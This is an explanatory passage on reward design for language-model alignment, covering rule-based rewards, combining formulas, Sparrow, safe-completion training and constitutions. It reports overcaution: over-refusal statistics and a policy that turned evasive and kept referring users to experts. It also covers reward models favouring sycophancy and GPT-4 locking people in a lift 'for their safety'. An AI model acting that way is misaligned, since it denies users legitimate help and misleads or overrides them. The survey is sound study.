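*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. This result supports matching the reward to the task, but the experiment did not test rules alongside a preference reward model.

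The disadvantage of the hybrid follows from its formula. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the difference in total reward is

$$\Delta R_{\text{tot}} = \big[R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) - R_{\text{rm}}(x,y')\big] + \sum_i w_i\big[\phi_i(x,y) - \phi_i(x,y')\big]$$

If both answers satisfy the rules equally well, the sum is zero and only the preference reward model's scores determine which answer is favoured. Suppose two essays are both free of slang, but one flatters the reader's political views with a false claim. If annotators tend to approve of that essay, training favours it, as in ordinary RLHF. The hybrid therefore still rewards sycophancy, length and unwarranted confidence wherever no rule opposes them.

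Even a rule that penalizes the fault may have too little weight to change the ranking. If the flattering essay leads by 1.5 points on the preference score and the rule subtracts 1 point for flattery, the essay still leads by half a point. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that a preference reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt, so a 1-point penalty can be decisive for one prompt and negligible for another. Fitting the weights to ranked examples helps, but only if the examples include answers that people would approve of but shouldn't.

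A developer can also limit the damage when collecting preferences by having annotators choose only between essays that experts have checked for accuracy. Their choices then cannot teach the reward model to favour an essay because of a persuasive error. The checking is expensive, and it does not stop the policy from later learning to make false claims that the reward model happens to score highly.

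## Weighing rules against each other and against helpfulness

A rule affects an answer's ranking only if its score has enough weight in the total reward. A developer may have twenty rule scores and a preference score for each answer, and must combine them into one number. The formula determines how much one serious violation lowers the total and whether helpfulness can make up for it.

### Four ways to combine the same scores

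Suppose that three rules for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets forbid recommending a dose, making a diagnosis and claiming to be a doctor. A grader estimates the probability that an answer follows each rule, and another model rates the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1. With these invented scores, four methods rank the same three answers in four different orders:

| Answer | Rule scores | Helpfulness | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Hard veto | Strict priority |
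|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation with a dose | 0.05, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0 | 3rd |
| General explanation | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2nd |
| Bare refusal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1st |

OpenAI's rule-based rewards and many rubrics use a weighted sum. Here, helpfulness has a weight of 1 and each rule a weight of one third. The answer with the dose ranks first because a sum lets helpfulness make up for a violation.

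The geometric mean of $n$ scores is the $n$th root of their product, and the combined score in the table is this mean times helpfulness. One very low score pulls the combined score down, and a score of zero makes it zero. The answer with the dose therefore drops to second place.

A hard veto gives no reward to an answer that breaks a rule, and rewards every other answer for helpfulness alone. In the table, an answer breaks a rule if it scores below 0.5 on that rule. A single false alarm from the grader removes an answer's whole reward, as in the strict *V-Rubrics* formula. If every answer in a batch breaks a rule, they all get zero reward and the policy cannot learn which was the least bad.

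A strict priority order ranks answers by the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. In this example, helpfulness comes last, and the refusal wins because it scores 1 on the first rule while the general explanation scores 0.9. A difference that small may only reflect the grader's uncertainty. If the developer rounded each rule score to 0 or 1, the two answers would tie on all three rules, and the general explanation would win on helpfulness.

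### Sparrow's two formulas

DeepMind's Sparrow used a geometric mean to choose which reply to show and a plain mean during training. In its strongest version, Sparrow drafted eight replies to each message, half of them based on search results, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. Glaese and colleagues calculated that score as follows:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pr}}} + e^{\bar{R}_{\text{pr}}}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_i\right)^{1/n}$$

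Here $R_{\text{pr}}$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{R}_{\text{pr}}$ is the average preference score on a validation set, and $R_i$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The fraction is always between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 for a reply with an average preference score.

In training, the team instead used the plain mean of the rule scores and added it to the preference score. The two kinds of mean treat a single violation very differently. Suppose a reply scores 0.01 on one rule and 1 on all the others:

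| Number of rules | Geometric mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 23 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

If a response scores 0.01 on one of Sparrow's 23 rules and 1 on the rest, the geometric mean is $0.01^{1/23} \approx 0.82$ and the plain mean is $22.01/23 \approx 0.96$. As with long rubrics, a violation lowers both means less as the list grows, even if the added rules have nothing to do with the conversation.

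The reranking formula allows a high preference score to make up for a rule violation, up to a limit. A reply that follows every rule and has an average preference score gets $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. To beat it, the reply that almost certainly breaks one of the 23 rules needs a preference fraction above $0.5/0.82 \approx 0.61$, meaning that people would choose it over the clean reply more than about 61% of the time. With the plain mean in the same formula, about 52% would be enough. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so the violating reply can never score above 0.82. If Sparrow has drafted a clean reply with a fraction above 0.82, the violating reply cannot beat it.

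These figures do not show how large the penalty was in training. Because the preference and rule scores have different ranges, the team rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them. If the plain mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.02 across replies, a drop from 1 to 0.96 becomes a penalty of about two standard deviations, which could easily change a ranking.

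Only the relative dilution remains after rescaling, because rescaling preserves the proportions between differences. Breaking one rule lowers the score a 23rd as much as breaking all of them. A clear violation of one rule also lowers the score as much as slight doubts about every rule, to 0.957 in both cases. A geometric mean would still give about 0.96 for the slight doubts but 0.82 for the clear violation.

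#### What the rule scores changed

Training on preference scores alone raised Sparrow's violation rate. Glaese and colleagues found that adding the rule scores to the reward lowered it, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts, and that doing both lowered it most.

Developers can therefore shift the balance by changing the prompts as well as the formula. Mu and colleagues found the same with OpenAI's rule-based rewards. When they changed the ratio of prompts that called for a refusal to prompts that called for an answer, safety and over-refusal changed too, even though the reward stayed the same.

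Sparrow got its best results on both preference and rule violations when reinforcement learning was combined with reranking. Reranking takes more computation for every reply, since the system must draft and score eight candidates, but a developer can change the reranking formula without retraining the policy. Glaese and colleagues would like future systems to let people adjust the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness at the time of use.

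### Setting the weights

Instead of averaging the rule scores, a developer can give each one its own weight. Mu and colleagues compared their fitted weights with weights they had set by hand for the five quality classes. Ideal answers got 1, answers with minor faults of style got 1/3, unacceptable and illogical answers got −1/3, and answers with disallowed content got −1. They trained one policy with these weights and another with all of them multiplied by ten. An automatic test of medium-sized policies gave these results:

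| Reward | Safe | Not over-refusing | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety data, no rules | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

(The paper's table of raw results appears to swap the headings for safety and over-refusal. The columns here follow the paper's text and its other results.)

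Both hand-set versions over-refused more than the fitted one. For the smaller weights, the difference is only 3.4 points, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.4, so it could be partly chance. The evidence is clearer for the larger weights. The policy trained with them was almost as safe as the one trained on human data and refused far fewer safe requests.

Training with the smaller weights almost completely failed to produce the ideal style of refusal. Those weights gave an ideal refusal only two thirds of a point more than one with minor faults, which was probably too little to outweigh differences in the preference model's scores. A developer who sets weights by hand has to guess the scale of the preference scores, whereas the fitting procedure uses those scores in its calculations.

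Even fitted weights are a compromise between prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for malware, and the preference model scores a working program 5 points above a refusal. The grader is 90% sure that the program is disallowed content, so the refusal wins only if the penalty $w$ satisfies

$$0.9\,w > 5, \quad\text{or}\quad w > 5.6$$

Another user asks how malware spreads. The preference model puts a good explanation just 0.4 points above a refusal, and the grader wrongly sees a 10% chance of disallowed content. The explanation wins only if

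$$0.1\,w < 0.4, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 4$$

No single weight gets both prompts right. Any weight above 4 makes the policy refuse the second user, and any weight below 5.6 makes it help the first user write malware, so weights between 4 and 5.6 fail on both. A more accurate grader would reduce the problem by giving the explanation a lower probability of containing disallowed content. Mu and colleagues also reduce it by using different features for each response type, but prompts of the same type can still need different weights.

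### When the rules contradict each other

Sometimes the rules themselves conflict. If one rule requires an answer and another requires a refusal, no reply can satisfy both. A weighted sum then favours the reply whose violation carries the smaller penalty, so the weights determine the outcome of a conflict that the people who wrote the rules may never have considered. If both rules are hard vetoes, every reply scores zero.

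Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the team identified a varied set of 300,000.

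Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. The team scored how far each response favoured each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for), and measured disagreement with the standard deviation:

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^{v}, \dots, r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

Here $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, and $D$ is computed on the value where the models' scores differ more. If six models score 5 on that value and six score 2, then $D$ is 1.5, the team's threshold for high disagreement. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

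The team expected disagreement between models to reveal faults in the written rules, and tested this on five OpenAI models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole spec and decided by majority whether each response complied. When ambiguous verdicts are counted as failures, all five models failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The share of scenarios in which all five failed rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

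If five models respond in different ways and all of them fail, there may be no response that complies with the rules. Or the request may be difficult enough that models both disagree and break clear rules. The figures alone cannot separate these explanations, but some individual cases point to faults in the rules. For example, some requests were for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Complying went against the safety rules, while refusing went against the instruction to "assume best intentions".

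Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see this as a violation of the rule that no topic is off limits, arguing that vaccine safety has become a contested political subject. But the essay's claim is false even if the subject is contested, so the refusals could also reflect a reasonable choice to put accuracy first.

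The rules also left gaps. When a user in a dangerous area wanted to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed all the responses. A reward based only on compliance would have treated them as equally good.

The judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.42. Some disagreements show that the rules were unclear about misleading omissions. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate.

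The results also depend heavily on the judging standard. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if an objection from any one judge was enough. The team designed the scenarios to force difficult choices, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary requests expose a contradiction.

### An order of authority

OpenAI settles many conflicts without weights by using an order of authority, the chain of command, to determine which instruction the model should follow. It does this because it considers its general goals "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict (OpenAI, 2025, Model Spec, 27 October edition).

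OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy in the Model Spec and every instruction in a conversation has a level of authority, and that the higher level prevails. Developers and users cannot override root-level and system-level rules, so the model should refuse to help make a bomb however the user phrases the request. Other policies are defaults. If a user asks the model to roast them (insult them for fun), the model should usually do so, because the request has more authority than the default policy against abuse.

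OpenAI published the current edition on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their products within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both. The new edition is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's autonomy, and care.

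In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi considers the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". Only the Model Spec can give root-level instructions. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weaker defaults that can be overridden without an explicit request. The duty to control and communicate side effects moved from root to user level, so users can now override it, although thezvi cites a Claude model's assessment that this makes no practical difference.

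Such an order works like the strict priority method, but it ranks instructions rather than answers. It can settle a conflict between a hard limit and a user's request, but not one between two principles at the same level. As thezvi points out, the five values often conflict. The model also has to judge whether a request falls under a hard limit, which was the difficulty with the research requests in the stress test.

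Publishing an order of authority also does not make a model follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines, and that the company is exploring new training methods to change this.

### Rewarding help within a safety limit

OpenAI's rule-based rewards depended on sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from this approach. A model trained to decide from the user's apparent intent can respond very differently to the same question. In the paper's example, o3 was asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. It gave full calculations when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when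 a slightly more suspicious version requested the same information.

Refusing also works poorly for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A general answer about how a virus spreads may be useful and harmless, while a detailed laboratory procedure may not be. A developer who can only choose between answering and refusing must either block students or risk helping an attacker.

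OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, judges the model's output instead. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to restrict responses that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but may not give detailed, targeted guidance. Intent still matters in extreme cases. If a user says they plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

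Training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that stays within the safety limits, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with the product of two scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, is high if the response does what the user asked or if it supports their underlying goals in another way, such as by suggesting a safe alternative. Invented scores for a dual-use question show the incentives:

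| Response | $s$ | $h$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Some borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| General explanation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A safety score of zero makes the reward zero, however helpful the response is. A bare refusal also earns little, so training favors responses that are both useful and safe. But a response with a milder violation can still earn the highest reward if it is helpful enough, as the borderline response does here. If the safety grader had given that response 0.5 instead of 0.7, its reward would have been 0.45, and the general explanation would have ranked first. The formula needs no weight, but the developer makes a similar choice when deciding how low a borderline response should score.

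Safe-completion training also reverses OpenAI's earlier preference for curt refusals by rewarding an explanation and alternatives. A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), falls between the two. It keeps the line between requests a model answers and those it refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

#### Results

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions. These two released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

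The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and a language model graded four responses to each. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. The trained model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though the team argues that these extra failures were probably less severe. Between the released models, safety improved by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

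Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled experiment. Part of this gain comes from how the team defined the scale. A bare refusal always gets the lowest mark, and a refusal with safety information or suitable alternatives gets a higher one, so a model trained to add them will score better even if users do not want them. The team also counted helpfulness only for safe responses. On benign and dual-use prompts, where users are more likely to have a legitimate need, the gains were small.

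The new models' unsafe responses were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A simple count of violations would not show this improvement.

The team also recruited outside reviewers to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without telling them which model had written which response:

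| Comparison | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh helpfulness and safety together. They never saw OpenAI's content policy, so the results suggest that the new reward matches other people's ideas of helpful and harmless, not only the company's. But the reviewers were experienced at office-type work and may not have recognised which technical details would help someone cause harm.

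## Choosing and wording the rules

Besides choosing a formula for combining scores, developers have to decide how narrow each rule should be, how to phrase it, whom to ask for it, and whether to let it change while the policy trains. There is less evidence on these choices than on graders, and some of it conflicts.

### Many narrow rules or one broad principle

A narrow rule specifies what the grader should look for, while a broad one can cover cases that nobody foresaw. Glaese and colleagues compared the two in the same experiment that revealed gaps in Sparrow's rules. They collected 1,078 conversations with Sparrow's base model. In 538 of them, participants tried to make the model break one specific rule on harm, and in the rest they probed the general rule. Other participants then rated the conversations against every rule.

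The raters agreed more closely about the specific rules than about the general one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals on Krippendorff's alpha do not overlap (0.47 to 0.59 for the specific rules and 0.29 to 0.46 for the general one).

The team also trained two classifiers to decide whether a conversation broke any rule, using 70% of the 538 conversations for training and the rest for testing. One classifier read the text of each specific rule in turn, and the team took its highest probability of a violation. The other gave a single verdict on safety and read no rule text. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless conversation:

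| Training data | Specific rules in the input | Single verdict, no rule text |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The classifier with the rules in its input still beat the other classifier when trained on half as much data. Needing less data matters when every new example exposes somebody to distressing text. However, the classifiers also differed in how they produced answers. The one with rules answered in words, as a language model normally does, while the other used a newly added output layer that had to learn its task from a few hundred examples. Neither classifier had the text of the general rule in its input, so the result is stronger evidence for including rules in the input than for making them specific.

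Specific rules also take more work to apply. Glaese and colleagues asked each person to check a conversation against at most five rules, because people cannot keep many in mind at once. Checking one conversation against all 23 of Sparrow's rules therefore takes five people, and checking it against 300 would take 60. The team expects its reward model to need further work before it can handle hundreds or thousands of rules. But developers can change the weights of specific rules, or settle conflicts between them, after they have collected the ratings.

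Even specific rules need interpretation. The instructions that Glaese and colleagues gave participants include a rule that forbids Sparrow from making assumptions about the user that the dialogue does not support. In one conversation, a user asked for help finding a boyfriend and then said they wanted someone kind and caring like Sparrow. Sparrow answered that the user was looking for a man and that it was "clearly not a male". Researchers who had helped build Sparrow needed several rounds of discussion to settle this short exchange. One thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it assumed only what the user had said, and the first agreed. Another then noticed that Sparrow had implied it had a gender, which might break a different rule.

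#### Training on "what's best for humanity"

At Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried the opposite extreme in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They tested whether a model could learn to behave well from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They wrote nine versions of it. Under one, a model chooses the response that a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer, and under another, the response that is less risky for humanity in the long run. They used the labelling step from constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two answers under a version drawn at random, and trained a preference reward model on the results.

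They compared this reward model with one trained on specific principles, four for each of five worrying traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. In the cleanest comparison, both reward models learned from the same questions and answers, so only the principles differed. They then tested both on nine sets of questions, in which each question had a harmless answer and a risky one. The reward model trained on specific principles did slightly better on average. The one trained on broad principles came close on several traits but did poorly on an AI's insistence on its own identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time.

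Reward models trained on the broad principles judged ordinary harm better than those trained on the specific traits, in a test of 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was more harmless. The best of the broad-principle models also beat a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This fits the argument for broad principles, since principles about power and self-preservation have little to do with insults or criminal advice.

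Kundu and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model that combined the broad principles with human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the policy nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with constitutional AI's longer list of principles. A third policy, trained without the helpfulness labels, became evasive after about 250 training steps and started to refer users to human experts. This evasive policy ranked as the safest of the three on an automatic harmfulness score.

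The principles were less general than the slogan sounds. Three of the nine versions explicitly concern the AI's own interests or desires, so they are close to the traits tested. Even the wider set of training questions came from a model that had been shown examples about the original five traits. A developer who wrote only "do what's best for humanity" and trained on everyday requests might get much weaker results. The method also worked on those traits only with the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters, but this size threshold from 2023 probably does not apply to newer models.

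Kundu and colleagues identify a deeper weakness. The approach leaves the model to decide what "good for humanity" means, and its interpretation depends on its training data and is likely to vary by language and era. Some effects were also hard to predict from the principles. None of the nine principles mentions political opinions, yet the trained policies became neutral on almost every question about beliefs and politics. For example, they declined to take a position when asked whether they would say that we should welcome immigrants. Some developers would like that neutrality.

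#### Judgement with a few fixed limits

Anthropic's later *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on broad principles. It favours cultivating good judgement over setting clear rules and decision procedures in most situations, and compares the model with experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to work without rigid checklists. It therefore explains the reasons behind its priorities, so that the model can weigh them in cases that no rule anticipated.

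Anthropic still has a few "hard constraints", such as the rule that Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says fixed rules make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, so it uses them where the stakes are highest. In other cases it considers them risky, because a model may apply them too rigidly or in situations they weren't written for.

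This constitution also differs from the short lists in constitutional AI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic used the earlier list for automated feedback but wrote the 2026 document as an extended explanation, hoping that a model that understands reasons will generalise better than one trained to follow rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also uses the document to create synthetic training data, so the document can influence the policy through examples as well as through a grader's verdicts.

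The experiments by Kundu and colleagues give this hope some support, because large models applied a broad principle to harms it didn't specify. But the researchers also warn that generalising from a broad principle can be unpredictable. The comparison with professionals is also incomplete, because colleagues, patients and licensing boards check a doctor's judgement. A model's judgement needs checks too, and they are harder to design when the model has to weigh several considerations. Two careful readers could then disagree about whether an answer complied, as Sparrow's raters did under the general rule.

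Broad principles can still come with guidance on how to apply them. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution contains definitions, worked examples, a ranking of priorities, and a distinction between strong and weak duties. These give a grader some of the guidance that a specific rule would, though they aren't meant to cover every case. A reward can reasonably use narrow rules for known and serious harms, and broad principles where a good answer depends heavily on context. Developers can then read the cases where the two disagree, which may show where a narrow rule is missing or too rigid.

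### How the wording changes the verdict

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how a principle's phrasing affects its usefulness. They gathered 185 principles from sources including Anthropic's earlier constitution, suggestions from the public, and psychological theories of human values. They then had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, use each principle to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations where people had already made that choice. The model's choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

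The team classified each principle as positive or negative, and as concerning a trait or a behaviour. Positive principles describe what a response should be, such as "most reliable", and negative ones describe what it should avoid, such as being aggressive. Trait principles concern a lasting quality, and behaviour principles concern an action, such as not giving advice. Positive principles matched people's choices more often than negative ones (odds ratio 1.27), while trait principles matched them slightly less often than behaviour principles (odds ratio 0.95).

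The 1.27 is an odds ratio, so it means 27% higher odds of agreement, not the 27% higher likelihood that the paper presents. If a negative principle matched people 55% of the time, its odds would be $0.55/0.45 \approx 1.22$. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, or a probability of about 61%, which is a gain of about six percentage points. By the same calculation, the difference between trait and behaviour principles is only about one point.

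Even the six-point difference may not come from wording, because the team sorted existing principles into categories instead of writing each one in both forms, so the positive and negative groups also differed in subject. For example, the principles on medical caution and financial advice each matched people's choices 51.3% of the time. Few ordinary conversations concern medicine or money, so these principles usually gave the grader no reason to prefer either answer. A principle about caring for loved ones reached 62.2%. The paper suggests that developers could keep the principles with the highest agreement, but they might then keep the one about loved ones and drop the ban on medical advice.

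#### Easy to agree with, hard to follow

After training, the advantage of positive principles disappeared. Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 58 Anthropic principles and another on 15 of them, using conversations about harm. Llama-3-8B compared each model's answers with the untrained model's, under one principle at a time. Eight of the ten principles on which the 58-principle model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. The 58-principle model beat the untrained model 62% of the time on medical caution but 25% on putting humanity first.

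The team suggests that models follow clear prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. The training data could also explain part of the pattern, because conversations about harm offer many chances to avoid something and fewer to benefit humanity. Errors by the judge may also contribute. Across all 58 principles, the trained model won only 45.5% of comparisons with the model before training, so it was slightly worse by its own constitution. Yet it resisted more attempts to bypass its safeguards and refused fewer harmless requests on separate safety benchmarks. Either Llama-3-8B applied the principles badly, or the benefits of training had little to do with following individual principles.

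The best-supported practical result is that a short list of principles can work about as well as a longer one, or better. The model trained on 15 principles resisted such attempts better than the one trained on 58 (0.68 against 0.58 on that benchmark) and was nearly equal on misuse (0.69 against 0.70). To choose the 15, the team looked at which principles led the grader to the same choices, removed redundant ones, and kept those that grouped together consistently across repeated analyses. This method needs no human labels, so a developer can use it to shorten a list before training.

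The better framing therefore depends on the purpose. A positive principle may describe what people like, but a prohibition is easier to train on and check.

### Reading rules as courts read statutes

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that one text can have several reasonable readings, a problem that lawyers know well but developers have neglected. In their example, GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. A couple unaware of a lockdown for a deadly virus ask to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety, and released them only later, when it judged that keeping them there would do more harm. The law's text was the same for both decisions, so the outcome depended on what GPT-4 counted as harm.

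To measure such ambiguity, the team rewrote 56 principles from Claude's earlier constitution as requirements and had five open models judge whether answers in real WildChat conversations complied. Disagreement on a conversation $s$ is the entropy of the verdicts:

$$D(s) = -\sum_{y} P_s(y)\,\log_2 P_s(y)$$

Here $P_s(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$. With two possible verdicts and five judges, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

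For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those the share was above 85%. One of the two requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

These shares make disagreement look more common than it is, because a single dissent counts. If each judge independently departed from the obvious verdict 13% of the time, about half of all conversations would have a dissent. Rewriting the principles probably added ambiguity as well. Under the original principles, a grader chose which of two responses better supported equality, which is possible even if the difference is small. Under the rewritten rule, every response must recognise equality. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one judge may fail an answer for never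 mentioning equality, while another passes it because the rule is irrelevant. A developer who turns a principle into a yes-or-no requirement should therefore state when it applies. Constitutional AI has no step that checks this, as He and colleagues point out.

#### Telling the grader how to read

Courts limit such disagreement with shared methods of interpretation. He et al. adapted 12 of these methods into instructions for the judges. One instruction is to read the rule narrowly, staying close to its text, and another is to read it broadly, to serve its purpose. The other ten come from more detailed legal conventions. Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though this tendency was weaker for some rules.

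The team tested the interpretation methods on the five rules with the most disagreement. On each rule, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they received no method. Many of the methods helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, which closely resembles Sparrow's, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The gains would probably be smaller on clearer rules, which have less room for improvement.

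Another remedy is to rewrite the rule. The team's general aim is to find a set of rules $C$ that solves

$$\min_{C}\;\Big[\max_{s}\, D_C(s) + \lambda\,\Omega(C)\Big]$$

The first term is the disagreement on the most disputed case. The second penalises undesirable changes, such as making the text much longer or harder to read, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. In the experiment, one model judged cases under all 12 methods, and a rewriter model repeatedly revised the rule to bring the verdicts closer together. He and colleagues report that both remedies made verdicts significantly more consistent.

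Judges can agree on a reading of a rule that its writers didn't intend. If a rule says "minimise harm", an instruction to count only physical injury could bring all the judges into agreement while allowing humiliating or threatening answers. Someone has to compare the agreed reading with the rule's intended meaning. Courts have records of why legislators passed a law, but He and colleagues observe that constitutions for AI usually lack an equivalent. Developers could provide one with little effort by writing a short note beside each rule, giving its purpose and a few difficult examples. Later readers could also use the notes to check whether a new verdict departs from earlier ones, roughly as courts use precedent in common law.

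### Experts, the public or a model

Sparrow's team based most of its rules on published research and consulted a legal expert on the rules about professional advice. Expertise helps most where non-experts would struggle to recognise a mistake. It is a weaker basis for deciding how politely an assistant should disagree or whether it should discuss politics, because people's values differ on these questions.

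Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, put these questions to the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant proposals, 275 remained.

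An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The team then ranked each statement $s$ by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.475. If 85% of each group agree, it scores about 0.72. The team accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers.

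About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour it wanted than behaviour it wanted to prevent. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
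| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

(The paper's table calls the last row "harmfulness", but its text treats the higher score as an advantage for the standard model.)

The standard model's lead of 22 Elo points means that people would choose its answer about 53% of the time, so the two were close. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test. It was also more willing to answer questions about facts that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model declined questions of political opinion more often.

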